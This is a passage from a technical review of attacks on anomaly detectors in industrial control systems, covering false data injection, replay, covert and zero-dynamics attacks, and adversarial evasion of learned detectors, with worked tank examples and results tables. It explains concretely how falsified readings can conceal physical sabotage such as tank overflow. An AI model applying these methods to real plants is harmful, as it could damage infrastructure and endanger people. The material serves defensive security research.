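Blakely calls the link between knowledge and tier a modelling assumption. He also warns that a value within its limits may still be one that the process could not reach, or one that would do no harm. The link is rather weak. T2 and T3 assume the same knowledge and differ in how much exposure the attacker will accept. One of the nine disturbances moves related signals together so that the physics still holds, and Blakely generates it at every tier, including T1 and T4, where the attacker isn't supposed to know the physics. The tiers work better as a scale of severity than as descriptions of four attackers. None of the disturbances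 is optimised against a detector, so an attacker who could optimise one would be stronger than any of the four.

### Which assumptions are demanding?

| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Signals controlled | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira and colleagues | Drive the process out of its safe region unnoticed | None for replaying readings; exact process model for zero-dynamics | One sensor, all actuators, or one of each | Four-tank laboratory rig |
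| Zizzo and colleagues | Hide an attack from the detector | Full knowledge of process and detector | Some of the signals sent to the detector | Recorded SWaT data |
| Erba and colleagues | Hide an attack from the detector | Full detector, or only its general type plus normal data | From a few sensors to all | Simulated water system; WADI, recorded and live |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | Hide an attack from the detector | No physical model | Selected sensor readings | Four published detectors |
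| Pasikhani and colleagues | Wear, poorer product, evasion | White-, grey- and black-box, with practice detectors | Timing of a few signals; the main text adds values | Simulation, then a liquid-mixing testbed |
| Ennaji and colleagues | Hide malicious network traffic | A guess at the detector's time window | Timing of the attacker's own messages | Two recorded datasets |
| Blakely | Disturb signals, mostly within plausible limits | Signal ranges, then physics; nothing about the detector | Signals chosen for each of nine disturbances | Simulator and records from a sodium facility |

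An exact process model is probably the most demanding assumption in the table. Even plant engineers often work with approximations. On the four-tank rig, the zero-dynamics attack became detectable as soon as a pump reached its limit.

Full knowledge of the detector is also a demanding assumption, and it may make evasion unnecessary. An attacker who can copy the detector's parameters and threshold from the computer it runs on may also be able to switch off its alarms, as the attackers did with conventional alarms in the US campaign of 2026. White-box evasion makes most sense for an attacker who has stolen a copy of the detector but cannot alter the one in use, or who fears that staff would notice if the alarms stopped working.

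It is hard to gain control of nearly every signal in a water network, but an attacker who captures the central SCADA system gets it with a single break-in. Normal data are easier to obtain, and Erba and colleagues' black-box attack still worked on WADI with about 16 hours of recordings. Choosing when to send one's own messages, as in the attack by Ennaji and colleagues, is easiest, since anyone who sends malicious traffic can do it.

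There are still good reasons to assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector. Plants run for decades, and in that time program files leak, contractors leave and researchers publish detector designs. Operators cannot easily tell whether someone has copied their detector. If a detector withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, it should also withstand one with the same access who knows less. Keeping the detector secret may also add little protection. When the attacker controlled every signal in the simulated water system, Erba and colleagues' white-box and black-box attacks both cut recall from 0.60 to 0.14.

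But worst-case tests can be uninformative. If a white-box attacker brings every detector's recall close to zero, as in the experiments of Pasikhani and colleagues, an engineer can't use the test to choose between them. The test is also a poor measure of risk, because most of the attackers in the documented incidents knew far less and got in through exposed controllers or default passwords. Teixeira and colleagues complained in 2012 that most research gave the attacker extensive knowledge and resources, and that few studies examined attacks that are detectable in principle but trigger no conventional alarm. Realistic assumptions, however, rest on guesses about attackers whom few people have observed. A defender who underestimates what attackers know will trust a detector that a better-informed attacker could defeat.

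It seems best to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system but can change only the signals that a realistic break-in would expose. Plant operators can work out which signals an attacker would reach by breaking into a particular PLC, but they cannot measure what an attacker has read or stolen. Erba and colleagues tested a similar case, with a white-box attacker who could read everything but change only the sensors connected to one PLC. The detector's recall fell from 0.60 to 0.34 in the simulated water system and from 0.68 to 0.12 on WADI.

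## Can false signals be undetectable in principle?

In an experiment by Erba and colleagues, the detector still flagged 14% of attacked samples when the attacker controlled every signal in the simulated water system. A better detector might have flagged more, unless the false readings were indistinguishable from true ones. Control theorists have worked out when this happens, and their results limit what any detector receiving the same signals can catch, whether engineers wrote its rules or a neural network learned them. But each result assumes an attacker with particular knowledge and access.

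### False readings that satisfy the equations

The operators of a power grid cannot measure everything they need to know, so software calculates the state of the grid from meter readings. This is called state estimation, and in its simplest form it rests on the model

z = Hx + e

where x is the state, z the readings, H a matrix describing how the readings depend on the state, and e the measurement error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then checks the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, and reports bad data if the length exceeds a threshold.

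Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows H can falsify readings without changing this residual at all. The attacker picks any error c for the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the two changes cancel:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

For example, suppose two pipes join into one, with a meter on each of the three pipes. The true flows are 10, 5 and 15 litres a minute. To make the first flow look like 12, the attacker chooses c = (2, 0), which gives a = (2, 0, 2) and readings of 12, 5 and 17. The first two readings still add up to the third, so the residual stays at zero.

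If the attacker falsifies only the first meter, the readings are 12, 5 and 15. The first two add up to 17, but the third is 15. When all three meters are equally accurate, the best fit spreads the discrepancy of 2 evenly among them and estimates the flows at about 11.33, 4.33 and 15.67. Each reading then differs from its estimate by two thirds of a litre, and the residual has a length of 2/√3, or about 1.15. With a threshold of 1, this residual would trigger an alarm.

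The attacker here needs to control two meters, and any two will do. Controlling only the first two, for example, would let the attacker report 12, 3 and 15. In general, if there are m meters and n unknown quantities, control of any m − n + 1 meters is always enough, and often far fewer will do. In simulations of five standard test grids, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that four well-chosen meters were enough to introduce some error. On the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker needed only 10 in most cases to give one chosen quantity a specific false value. However, an attacker who controlled 30% of the meters, chosen at random, could construct an attack only about 60% of the time on the largest grid and about 10% of the time on the next largest.

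The theorem assumes that the attacker knows H exactly, but power companies usually keep H secret. It also uses a linear approximation of the grid. Later researchers have relaxed both assumptions. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) constructs attacks on the full nonlinear equations without knowing the electrical parameters of the lines. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the nonlinear case geometrically. In the water meter example, the consistent readings form a flat plane, on which the third reading equals the sum of the first two. In an alternating-current grid, the consistent readings form a curved surface. False readings that stay on this surface can pass a residual test, but finding them is harder than adding Hc.

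### Replay and the estimator's memory

The test above compares readings taken at the same moment. A detector can also check how each reading follows from earlier readings and commands. Recorded readings that an attacker replays fit one another over time because they came from the real process, but to go undetected they must also fit the controller's current commands.

Mo and Sinopoli worked out in 2009 when they do. They assumed a linear process with random noise and a Kalman filter, an estimator that predicts each reading and then corrects its estimate by part of the error. The controller acts on that estimate. A chi-squared detector adds up the squared residuals over a recent window, scaled by their normal variance. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, summarise the result, which depends on one matrix:

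𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC)

A describes how the state evolves on its own, B how commands change it and C how the sensors measure it. L is the strength of the controller's response, K is the strength of the estimator's correction, and I is the identity matrix. If 𝒜 is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any vector towards zero, the detector's alarm rate during the replay returns to its false-alarm rate. For example, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate then raises alarms only 1% of the time during the attack. If 𝒜 is unstable, the probability of detection approaches 100%.

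This is because the effect of the estimator's starting point fades. When the replay begins, its estimate differs from the one it held when the attacker began recording. It then receives the same readings as it did during the recording, so the only difference is the initial one, which each time step multiplies by 𝒜. Suppose a controller adjusts a tank's inflow to correct half of the level error every minute, and the estimator corrects 40% of its prediction error. Then 𝒜 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the estimates start 10 centimetres apart, the gap is 3 centimetres after one minute, 0.9 after two and 0.27 after three. An alarm may sound at the start, but if the detector doesn't catch the attack in the first few minutes, it probably won't catch it later.

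However, *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that 𝒜 can be unstable even when the controller and the estimator are each stable. In such a plant, a replay can be detected without any special defence.

In other plants, the defender can add a secret random signal, called a watermark, to the commands. Its effects will be missing from the recording. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends this idea to nonlinear processes. It gives conditions under which watermarking causes no false alarms and detects every replay, although detection is guaranteed only for a limited time after the replay begins.

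### Covert attacks

A secret signal is less useful if the attacker can let its effects through. The covert attack, which the control engineer Roy Smith proposed, does this by subtracting only the disturbance's own effect from the readings. If the attacker adds a disturbance a to the true commands u of a linear process, the reported readings are

y(u + a) − Ga = y(u)

where y(u) are the readings that the commands u would produce and G is the attacker's model of how a change in the commands changes the readings. The control room receives the normal response to its own commands, including any secret ones.

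In the first section's water tank, the attacker could slow the pump so that it draws off 10 litres a minute instead of 20. The water then rises an extra half-centimetre every minute. The attacker subtracts the total extra rise from the level reading before it reaches the PLC and, if the pump has a flow meter, reports a flow of 20. Suppose the attack begins at 40 centimetres, just as the valve opens. Forty minutes later the reported level reaches 80 and the PLC closes the valve on time, but the actual level is 100 and the tank is full.

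*A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) defines an attack as covert only if it leaves the received readings unchanged for every starting state, every sequence of commands and all later times. The attacker needs an exact model of the system to achieve this. If the attacker believes that the tank's floor measures 2.1 square metres instead of 2, the subtraction falls short by 0.024 centimetres a minute, or nearly a centimetre after forty minutes. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) notes that the possible damage is unbounded when the attacker knows the system perfectly. A useful estimate of the risk must therefore account for errors in the attacker's model.

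Covert attacks can also work on nonlinear processes. In *Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), the attacker reads the original commands, simulates the readings they would have produced and reports those. This replaces the subtraction with a complete simulation, so the attacker still needs an accurate model and has to intercept every command, including any secret ones.

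Smith's proposal left open how an attacker would get the model. According to the survey *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025), researchers have since designed attacks that learn it from intercepted data, in some cases with neural networks. Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, assume an attacker who starts without a model and learns how the process behaves while staying within the detector's limits. In their simulation, the attacker could then steer an electric motor unnoticed. They prove that the attack stays hidden in its first and last phases but have only numerical evidence for the middle one. They also assume a linear process without noise. The result weakens the case for keeping the plant model secret as a defence, but a noisy plant with dozens of interacting signals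 would be much harder to learn.

### The general condition

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, put these attacks into one framework. They call an attack undetectable if the readings it produces could also have come from some normal run of the process:

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) for all times t

Here x₁ is the true starting state, u stands for everything the attacker changes, and x₂ is a starting state that would produce the same readings with no attack. The model is linear. The attacker knows the process and its state at every moment and has unlimited computing power.

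The two starting states need not be the same. Suppose the level sensor in the tank under-reports by 20 centimetres from the moment the detector is switched on, so that the true level is 60 and the reported level is 40. From then on, the reported level rises and falls as it would in a tank that started at 40. It changes every minute at the rate given by inflow minus outflow, as it should, but the tank overflows when the reported level reaches 80.

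Someone who measured the starting level with a rod would discover the attack. If an attacker introduced the same error later, the readings would suddenly drop by 20 centimetres. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) studies how knowing the starting state helps a detector. Without that knowledge, zero-dynamics attacks, like the one that emptied a tank on the four-tank rig, can be undetectable.

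Following the process over time makes an attacker's task considerably harder. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a detector that only compares simultaneous readings cannot detect any attack on the process itself if the attacker leaves the readings alone. The readings still agree because they correctly describe the disturbed process. On a test grid with 14 nodes, such a detector also misses false readings from as few as four meters. But if the defender can trust one measurement of an electrical angle on that grid, a detector that follows the grid over time can reconstruct the entire state from that measurement. It can then expose any falsification of the other readings, however many the attacker controls. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who can also disturb the grid itself.

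The model assumes an extremely powerful attacker, but some of the resulting attacks need little of that power. In a simulated water network with two reservoirs, three tanks and seven pressure sensors, the attacker steals water from one reservoir, falsifies the readings from the pressure sensor there, and adjusts a nearby pump to make up for the lost pressure. The other six sensors show nothing unusual because the pressures they measure are normal. The attacker has to know how the reservoir affects the pump, but doesn't need to understand the rest of the network. Adding pressure sensors further along would not help the defender, but a flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would, unless the attacker falsified that too.

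A power grid example shows why the position of sensors matters as much as their number. An attacker disturbs two points in a grid with three generators, and the defender's sensors measure only the first generator. Both disturbances can reach the sensors only through that generator, so the attacker can make them cancel each other out there. The other two generators become unstable while the first runs normally. If the defender moves one sensor to another part of the grid, the disturbances can reach the sensors by separate paths and no longer cancel completely. An attacker could then hide only if the defender did not know the state of the grid when the attack began.

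Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove that secret test signals do not remove undetectable attacks from a linear process. The signal's effect adds to the attack's effect, so an attack that is invisible without the signal is also invisible with it. Watermarking still works against replay because the recording lacks the effect of the new signal. Replay is easy for an attacker with wide access, but it is not the hardest attack to detect.

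The proof depends on the effects being additive. In a nonlinear process, the response to a secret signal can depend on the true state. For example, water drains faster from a fuller tank, so briefly opening the drain without announcing it could reveal that the level is 100 centimetres, not the reported 80. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to notice the opening and falsify the response to it.

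### Hiding in the noise

Few attackers need to be strictly undetectable. Sensor readings contain noise, so detectors tolerate some deviation, and an attack can succeed by staying within that tolerance. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that undetectable attacks remain undetectable when there is noise, and that noise can also hide other attacks. Those other attacks do leave evidence, however, which a different detector could find.

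Suppose the tank's reported level falls a further 0.1 centimetres below its true level every minute. The difference between the forecast and the reading normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres and is independent from one minute to the next. The alarm sounds when the difference reaches three standard deviations, or 0.6 centimetres. The drift raises the alarm rate only from about 0.3% of minutes to about 0.6%, or from one alarm every six hours to one every two and a half hours. After 200 minutes the reported level is 20 centimetres too low, enough to make the tank overflow.

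A detector that averaged the residuals over those 200 minutes would find the drift easily. The average would be 0.1 centimetres, about seven times the variation expected by chance. A patient attacker can make this test less useful. If a total error of D centimetres builds up evenly over N minutes and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average residual stands out from chance by a factor of

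D / (σ√N)

With D at 20 and σ at 0.2, the factor is 7 if the attacker introduces the error over 200 minutes, but only about 1 if the attacker spreads the same error over a week. At that slower rate, the average is indistinguishable from noise, but the tank still overflows. The slow attack fails if staff check the true level once a day, because the comparison reveals the accumulated error. It also fails if the process corrects itself. A warm room, for example, loses heat to the outside, so small errors do not accumulate over a week as they do in a tank.

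When a process is linear and its noise is well understood, one can calculate how much damage an attacker can do without crossing a detection threshold. *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) examines an attacker who tries to steer a process to a chosen state while keeping the probability of detection below a fixed limit. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the set of states an attacker can reach while remaining unlikely to trigger a chi-squared detector. This set is more informative to an engineer than a detection rate because it shows whether the attacker can reach a dangerous level or pressure before an alarm.

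### Do the limits apply to learned detectors?

A machine-learning detector cannot distinguish an attack from a normal run if both give it the same signals. Its score depends only on those signals, so both runs get the same score, however large the model is and however much data or computing power went into training it. If the signals are noisy but have the same statistical distribution in both cases, the detector's recall equals its false-alarm rate.

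Liu, Ning and Reiter's theorem carries over exactly to principal component analysis. False data added along the main directions of the normal data, such as the diagonal of pump speed and outflow, leave the residual unchanged. The readings that an autoencoder reproduces well form a curved counterpart to this diagonal.

But a learned detector may catch attacks that the theorems class as undetectable, because it can use information that they leave out. A residual test on the three water meters accepts readings of 12, 5 and 17 as well as 10, 5 and 15, because in both cases the first two flows add up to the third. A model trained on the plant's records might have learned that the first flow never exceeds 11 at night, so it could raise an alarm if the meters showed 12, 5 and 17 then. PCA's second score is a simple version of this check, since it measures how far a state is from the average. However,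 rare but legitimate states also cause alarms, and an attacker who knows the plant's usual patterns can choose a false state that looks ordinary for the time of day.

Learned detectors can also fall well short of the theoretical limit. On WADI, the white-box attacker of Erba and colleagues escaped detection most of the time while changing only the sensors of one PLC. The other sensors still reported true values, and some of them probably contradicted the false ones. If so, the data contained the information needed to detect the attack, but the autoencoder failed to use it. A detector that scores each sensor separately also ignores contradictions between sensors.

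Better training may help in those cases, but detecting a covert attacker who has an exact model and full access requires new information, such as a sensor on a separate network or a manual check of the level. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues similarly argue that a detector that only observes can fail against attackers who know the model and can access the signals, so defenders should also act on the system. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) takes this approach by connecting an auxiliary system that has its own communication channels.

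An experiment can show that an attack is detectable if a single detector catches it at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Showing that no detector could catch it requires a proof, because even a hundred detectors that miss it may all fail to use the same evidence.

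## Can falsified readings get past a trained detector?

In experiments, falsified readings usually get past trained detectors. Researchers acting as attackers have brought the recall of several published detectors close to zero, sometimes by changing only three or four signals out of dozens. Most of these researchers assumed that the attacker could send false readings to the detector while damaging the process by other means. One team tested false readings that had to both evade the detector and make the PLC cause the damage, and found that the readings that evaded the detector no longer caused damage.

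In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained detector unchanged and manipulates its input data so that it scores the attack as normal.

### The attacker's problem

Let x(t) be the readings that the disturbed process really produces at time t, and x̃(t) the readings that the attacker reports instead. The attacker looks for false readings that meet three conditions:

1. score(x̃(1), …, x̃(t)) < τ at every time t
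2. x̃ᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) for every signal i outside S
3. the whole sequence x̃ belongs to P

Here τ is the alarm threshold, S is the set of signals the attacker can reach, and P is the set of sequences the process could plausibly produce. The third condition restricts the attacker only if a person or another program checks it.

Suppose the attacker holds open the valve of the water tank from the first section after the level has passed 80 centimetres. If S contains the level, the inflow and the valve state, the attacker can report a closed valve, no inflow and a falling level, which meets all three conditions. If S contains only the level, any reported level that stops rising is inconsistent with the true inflow and valve state, and the attack works only if the detector misses the inconsistency.

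Researchers turn these conditions into different goals. Erba and colleagues reduce the detector's average error as far as they can at each time step. Others require that the detector raise no alarm and try to keep S small.

### Gradients and imitation

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of the detector's score, which is the rate at which the score changes with each reading. The PCA detector in the first section had learned that a pump's speed and its outflow rise and fall together. If a is the speed and b the outflow, both in standard deviations from their average, the score is the squared residual, (a − b)²/2. A fast pump with little outflow, (1, −1), scores 2. Suppose the attacker can change only the reported outflow. The gradient for that reading is −2, so raising the reading by 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.2. The attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and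 repeats. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker can stop once the reported outflow is just above 0.

The same method works on a neural network, because the software that trains networks already calculates gradients to adjust their internal weights. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the readings, leaving the weights unchanged.

A black-box attacker can't calculate a gradient, but can record normal operation and learn how the signals are related. An attacker who has learned that outflow follows pump speed would report an outflow of 1, and the residual would be zero. Erba and colleagues did this with their own autoencoder, which turned each abnormal set of readings into a similar normal one. They then had to correct the output, for example by rounding a value such as 0.8 for a pump that can only be off (0) or on (1).

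Their white-box attacker did not use gradients. It found the reading that contributed most to the error, tried other values from that reading's normal range on a copy of the detector, kept the value that lowered the error most, and moved on to the next reading. It stopped once the error was below the threshold, so in one WADI attack they plotted, the error stayed close to the threshold, whereas the imitation attack brought it down to around zero.

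A forecasting detector is harder to attack than an autoencoder, because the false readings also change the forecasts. For example, a level sensor reports 60 centimetres, the detector forecasts 61 for the next minute, and the true level is then 62. If the attacker reports 61, the residual (the difference between the reading and the forecast) disappears, but the next forecast is 62 instead of 63. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, found that a step along the gradient often made the residuals larger once they had recalculated the forecasts. For one flow sensor, the best step was in the opposite direction. They had to test the size of each step before taking it, which attacks on image classifiers often don't require.

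They also found a much simpler method, in which the attacker reports the detector's own forecast as the next reading, so the residual for that signal is always zero. The attacker needs a copy of the forecasting network, but doesn't need a model of the plant or the alarm threshold. However, this doesn't reduce the residuals for signals that the attacker can't change.

### How many signals does it take?

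Erba and colleagues gave the attacker read access to everything, varied the number of signals the attacker controlled, and measured the recall of the autoencoder detector described in the first section.

| Signals controlled | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated water system, recall 0.60 without concealment** | | | |
| All 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
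| 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Those of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| **WADI testbed, recall 0.68 without concealment** | | | |
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

When the attacker controlled every signal, replay worked at least as well as either computed attack, and it requires no knowledge of the detector. The white-box attack was clearly better when the attacker controlled only a few signals. On WADI, it needed only four of the 82 signals to cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

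The rows for 10, 4 and 2 signals make the attacks look more effective than they would probably be in practice, because the researchers chose, for each attack, the signals that an attacker with full control had changed most often. A real break-in is unlikely to expose exactly those signals. The one-PLC rows are more realistic, and they still show a large loss of recall.

Replay sometimes helped an attacker who controlled fewer than 95% of the signals, although the paper's summary says it backfires below that level. In the simulation, it raised recall in most cases, to as much as 0.94 with 25 signals, but replaying all the signals of one PLC cut recall to 0.36, almost as low as with the white-box attack. On WADI, replaying between 15 and 60 signals raised recall, while replaying ten or fewer lowered it somewhat. The researchers replayed the signals that suited the white-box attack, and a different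 choice might have suited replay better. Replay probably works better when the replayed signals belong together. Signals from one PLC often describe the same equipment, so old values for all of them may contradict the live data less than old values for a few signals from different PLCs.

The black-box figures on WADI are also less certain than they appear in the table. For an attacker with only 16 hours of recordings, the paper gives a recall of 0.24 in the main text and 0.50 in an appendix. Both are lower than 0.68, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a plant operator.

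### Hiding an attack from beginning to end

A detector with a recall of 0.14 may still give staff many alarms. The simulated water system reports every 15 minutes, so a 50-hour attack produces 200 samples, and the detector would flag about 28 of them. Recall is an average, though, so some attacks may have stayed hidden throughout.

Zizzo and colleagues used a stricter standard and counted an attack as hidden only if the detector raised no alarm for its whole duration. They used SWaT's flow and level sensors, pumps and valves, but left out its chemical sensors, many of which had drifted from the training data even without an attack. Their detector was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type designed for sequences, which forecast each signal one step ahead. They first tightened its thresholds to make the attacker's task harder. The recording contains 36 attacks, which they counted as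 34 because two pairs ran together.

| Signals monitored | Recall without concealment | Attacks detected | Of these, hidden | Average number of signals falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 flow and level sensors | 0.82 | 24 of 34 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 sensors and actuators | 0.83 | 29 of 34 | 27 | 3.74 |

The three failures were due to random sensor noise that the attacker couldn't foresee.

The number of sensors an attacker had to falsify varied widely between attacks. Hiding an attack that had set off alarms on fewer than six of the 12 sensors took 1.4 falsified sensors on average, while hiding one that had set off alarms on six or more took 5.63. One attack, meant to run a tank too low, had set off alarms on four sensors, and the attacker silenced all four by falsifying a single level sensor. The false level changed the network's forecasts for the other three, so their true readings were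 now close enough to the forecasts not to set off alarms.

Replay did much worse here. With all 26 signals monitored, it falsified an average of 10.26 signals and still failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could replay only the 12 sensors of the first row, it hid only two.

This attacker could predict the plant's readings unusually well, because the researchers gave it the recorded data as a model of the plant and added only some noise to the detector's copy. The attacker could therefore plan the false readings for the whole attack in advance and start altering readings up to 400 seconds before the attack began. It could also choose individual sensors from any PLC. The averages of 2.87 and 3.74 describe how sensitive the detector is, and an attacker at a real plant would probably need to alter more signals.

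### Does a false reading that passes one detector pass another?

An attacker without a copy of the detector has to prepare falsified readings without testing them on it. Erba and colleagues tried their black-box attack on two more detectors, which they rebuilt from published descriptions and trained on the simulated water system. When the attacker controlled all 43 signals, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the data. When the attacker controlled ten signals, recall fell to 0.29 for the LSTM and 0.38 for the convolutional network.

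The attacks of Zizzo and colleagues carried over less reliably to a retrained detector, even though it had the same design and training data as the original. Of the 23 attacks on the 12 sensors that the original detector missed, the retrained one also missed 18. Of the 27 missed attacks on all 26 signals, it missed 15. Among the attacks on the 12 sensors, those that began by copying the detector's forecasts carried over best, and only two failed to do so.

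In the pump example, an attacker who follows the gradient and stops at a reported outflow of 0.1 gets a score of about 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5 but above one of 0.3. An attacker who imitates normal operation and reports an outflow of 1 goes undetected at either threshold. Keeping the exact threshold secret therefore helps against attackers who stop just below it, but does little against those who imitate normal data well.

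All of these detectors had learned to predict or reproduce normal readings, so the experiments don't show that an attack would also work against a different kind of detector.

### A test on a running plant

Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks live on WADI. They trained the autoencoder on 15 hours of normal operation, using 62 sensors that reported every 10 seconds, and had it average errors over five minutes. In seven hours without an attack, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes. The detector flagged four of the five manipulations when the readings were true, and none when either the white-box or the black-box attack falsified them.

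The test shows that an attacker can compute convincing false readings while a plant is running. However, the test was small and the attacker controlled every signal. The researchers didn't repeat it with an attacker confined to one PLC. They also only simulated falsifying the readings, so the test provides little evidence of how hard it would be to intercept them.

### Adding physical rules

Engineers can combine a neural network with written rules, such as one that inflow must be zero when the valve is closed. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) examines this combination with a recurrent network on SWaT and WADI. Rule checkers easily caught false readings generated from the gradient alone, because following the gradient lowers the network's score but does not ensure that the valve state and inflow agree.

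The attacker therefore needs a second step. Valves and pumps have only a few possible states, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually, and trying every combination takes too long when there are many. The study uses a genetic algorithm to search for a combination that passes both the rules and the network with as little extra change as possible. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate combinations, keeps those that come closest to satisfying the rules, and mixes and alters them to produce the next set.

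Rules make an attack harder by adding constraints that the attacker must know about and by forcing the attacker to falsify actuator states as well as sensor readings. An attacker who controls only the level sensor can't run this search, because it works by changing the reported states of valves and pumps.

### Constant values and other crude falsifications

Some published detectors fail to detect much cruder attacks. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors from leading security conferences, none of which used a neural network, against three attacks: reporting each signal's long-term average as a constant, reporting random noise around that average, and replay. An attacker can prepare all three in advance from recordings of normal operation. The table gives recall when the attacker falsified every signal that the detector used.

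| Detector | Data | True readings | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the pattern of one sensor over time | One SWaT level sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Extracts rules from normal data | Simulated water system, 43 signals | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Forecasts one sensor from its past values | One pressure sensor in the same simulation | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
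| Support vector machine (SVM), which separates normal from abnormal examples | Simulated SWaT, three sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A constant reading defeats the second detector because many of its rules apply only when something changes. A rule such as "when the valve opens, the inflow rises" can't be broken if the valve never appears to open. The detector therefore classifies a plant with frozen readings as normal, though a person watching the operator display would soon notice that every value had frozen. The attacker cut the detector's recall to 0.01 by falsifying only four of the 43 signals, with either constant or replayed readings. The autoencoder did better in the same simulated system, where replaying a few scattered signals generally made it raise more alarms.

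The third detector forecasts each value from earlier ones, so after a run of identical values it forecasts nearly the same value, and the residual is close to zero. Adding noise as strong as the sensor's normal variation made the attack detectable, because real pressure doesn't jump randomly from one report to the next. When Erba and Tippenhauer halved the noise, the detector's recall fell below 0.01.

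The SVM resisted every attack except full replay. When the attacker could replay only two of the SVM's three sensors, recall was still 0.77. The SVM compares the three sensors' readings with their readings 100 time steps later, so it checks both how the sensors agree and how they change. Erba and Tippenhauer removed each check in turn. Without the later readings, holding each sensor at its median value reduced recall from 0.99 to 0. With only one sensor, all three attacks reduced recall to 0. The original SVM was trained on labelled attacks, but a version trained only on normal data was just as resistant, so the labelled attacks don't explain its success.

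This is good evidence that a detector should check several signals together over time, but weak evidence that the SVM is safe. The SVM monitored only three simulated sensors and raised false alarms on 4% of normal samples. White-box attacks on SVMs exist, but Erba and Tippenhauer left them out because an attacker can't prepare them without access to the detector. They also rebuilt the second and third detectors themselves and couldn't reproduce the second one's published results on SWaT or WADI, so some of the second detector's weakness may come from their version.

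### Graph networks and transformers

The detectors in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Newer ones often use a graph network, which represents each sensor as a node and predicts its readings from those of linked sensors, or a transformer, which learns which parts of a long sequence to weigh most heavily. Both can capture more complicated dependencies but aren't necessarily harder to evade.

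An attacker can exploit the links between sensors in a graph network. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) studies an attacker who knows which sensors are linked and can change their readings but not the links. The attacker can falsify the sensor that would raise the alarm, which is a direct attack, or the sensors that influence its prediction, which is an indirect one. In the tank, an indirect attacker would leave an abnormal level reading alone and falsify the inflow until the network predicted that level. The LSTM that Zizzo and colleagues attacked had the same weakness, since one false level reading silenced alarms on three other sensors. Protecting only the most important sensors may therefore not be enough if an attacker can still change the ones used to predict them.

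The detectors in Pasikhani and colleagues' 2026 study included a transformer. It takes in 256 time steps at once, whereas the older detectors of Erba and colleagues used only a few. But the attacker in the 2026 study mainly delays signals, so the study provides little evidence on whether false values would get past a transformer.

Some newer work studies supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples of normal operation and attacks. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) alters recorded SWaT attacks and trains such detectors on the altered versions to recognise disguised attacks.

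### When the PLC acts on the same false reading

*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks and PCA* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that detectors are not easy to evade. The attacker in the paper knows everything about the detector, including its weights, but can falsify only the readings that sensors send to the PLC. The PLC acts on the same false reading that the detector scores, so that reading must both cause the damage and look normal.

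Researchers took 18 SWaT attacks that began with a false sensor reading and used the gradient to search for versions that a convolutional network would accept. In one attack, a false high reading makes the PLC run a tank too low. When the network monitored only that level sensor, the search found a reading that stayed high without raising an alarm. When the network monitored one more signal, the search still found a reading that it accepted, but the reading was too low to have this effect. Autoencoders gave the same result. For some other attacks, the search failed even when only one signal was monitored. When the researchers also limited how far each reading could move, the search failed every time.

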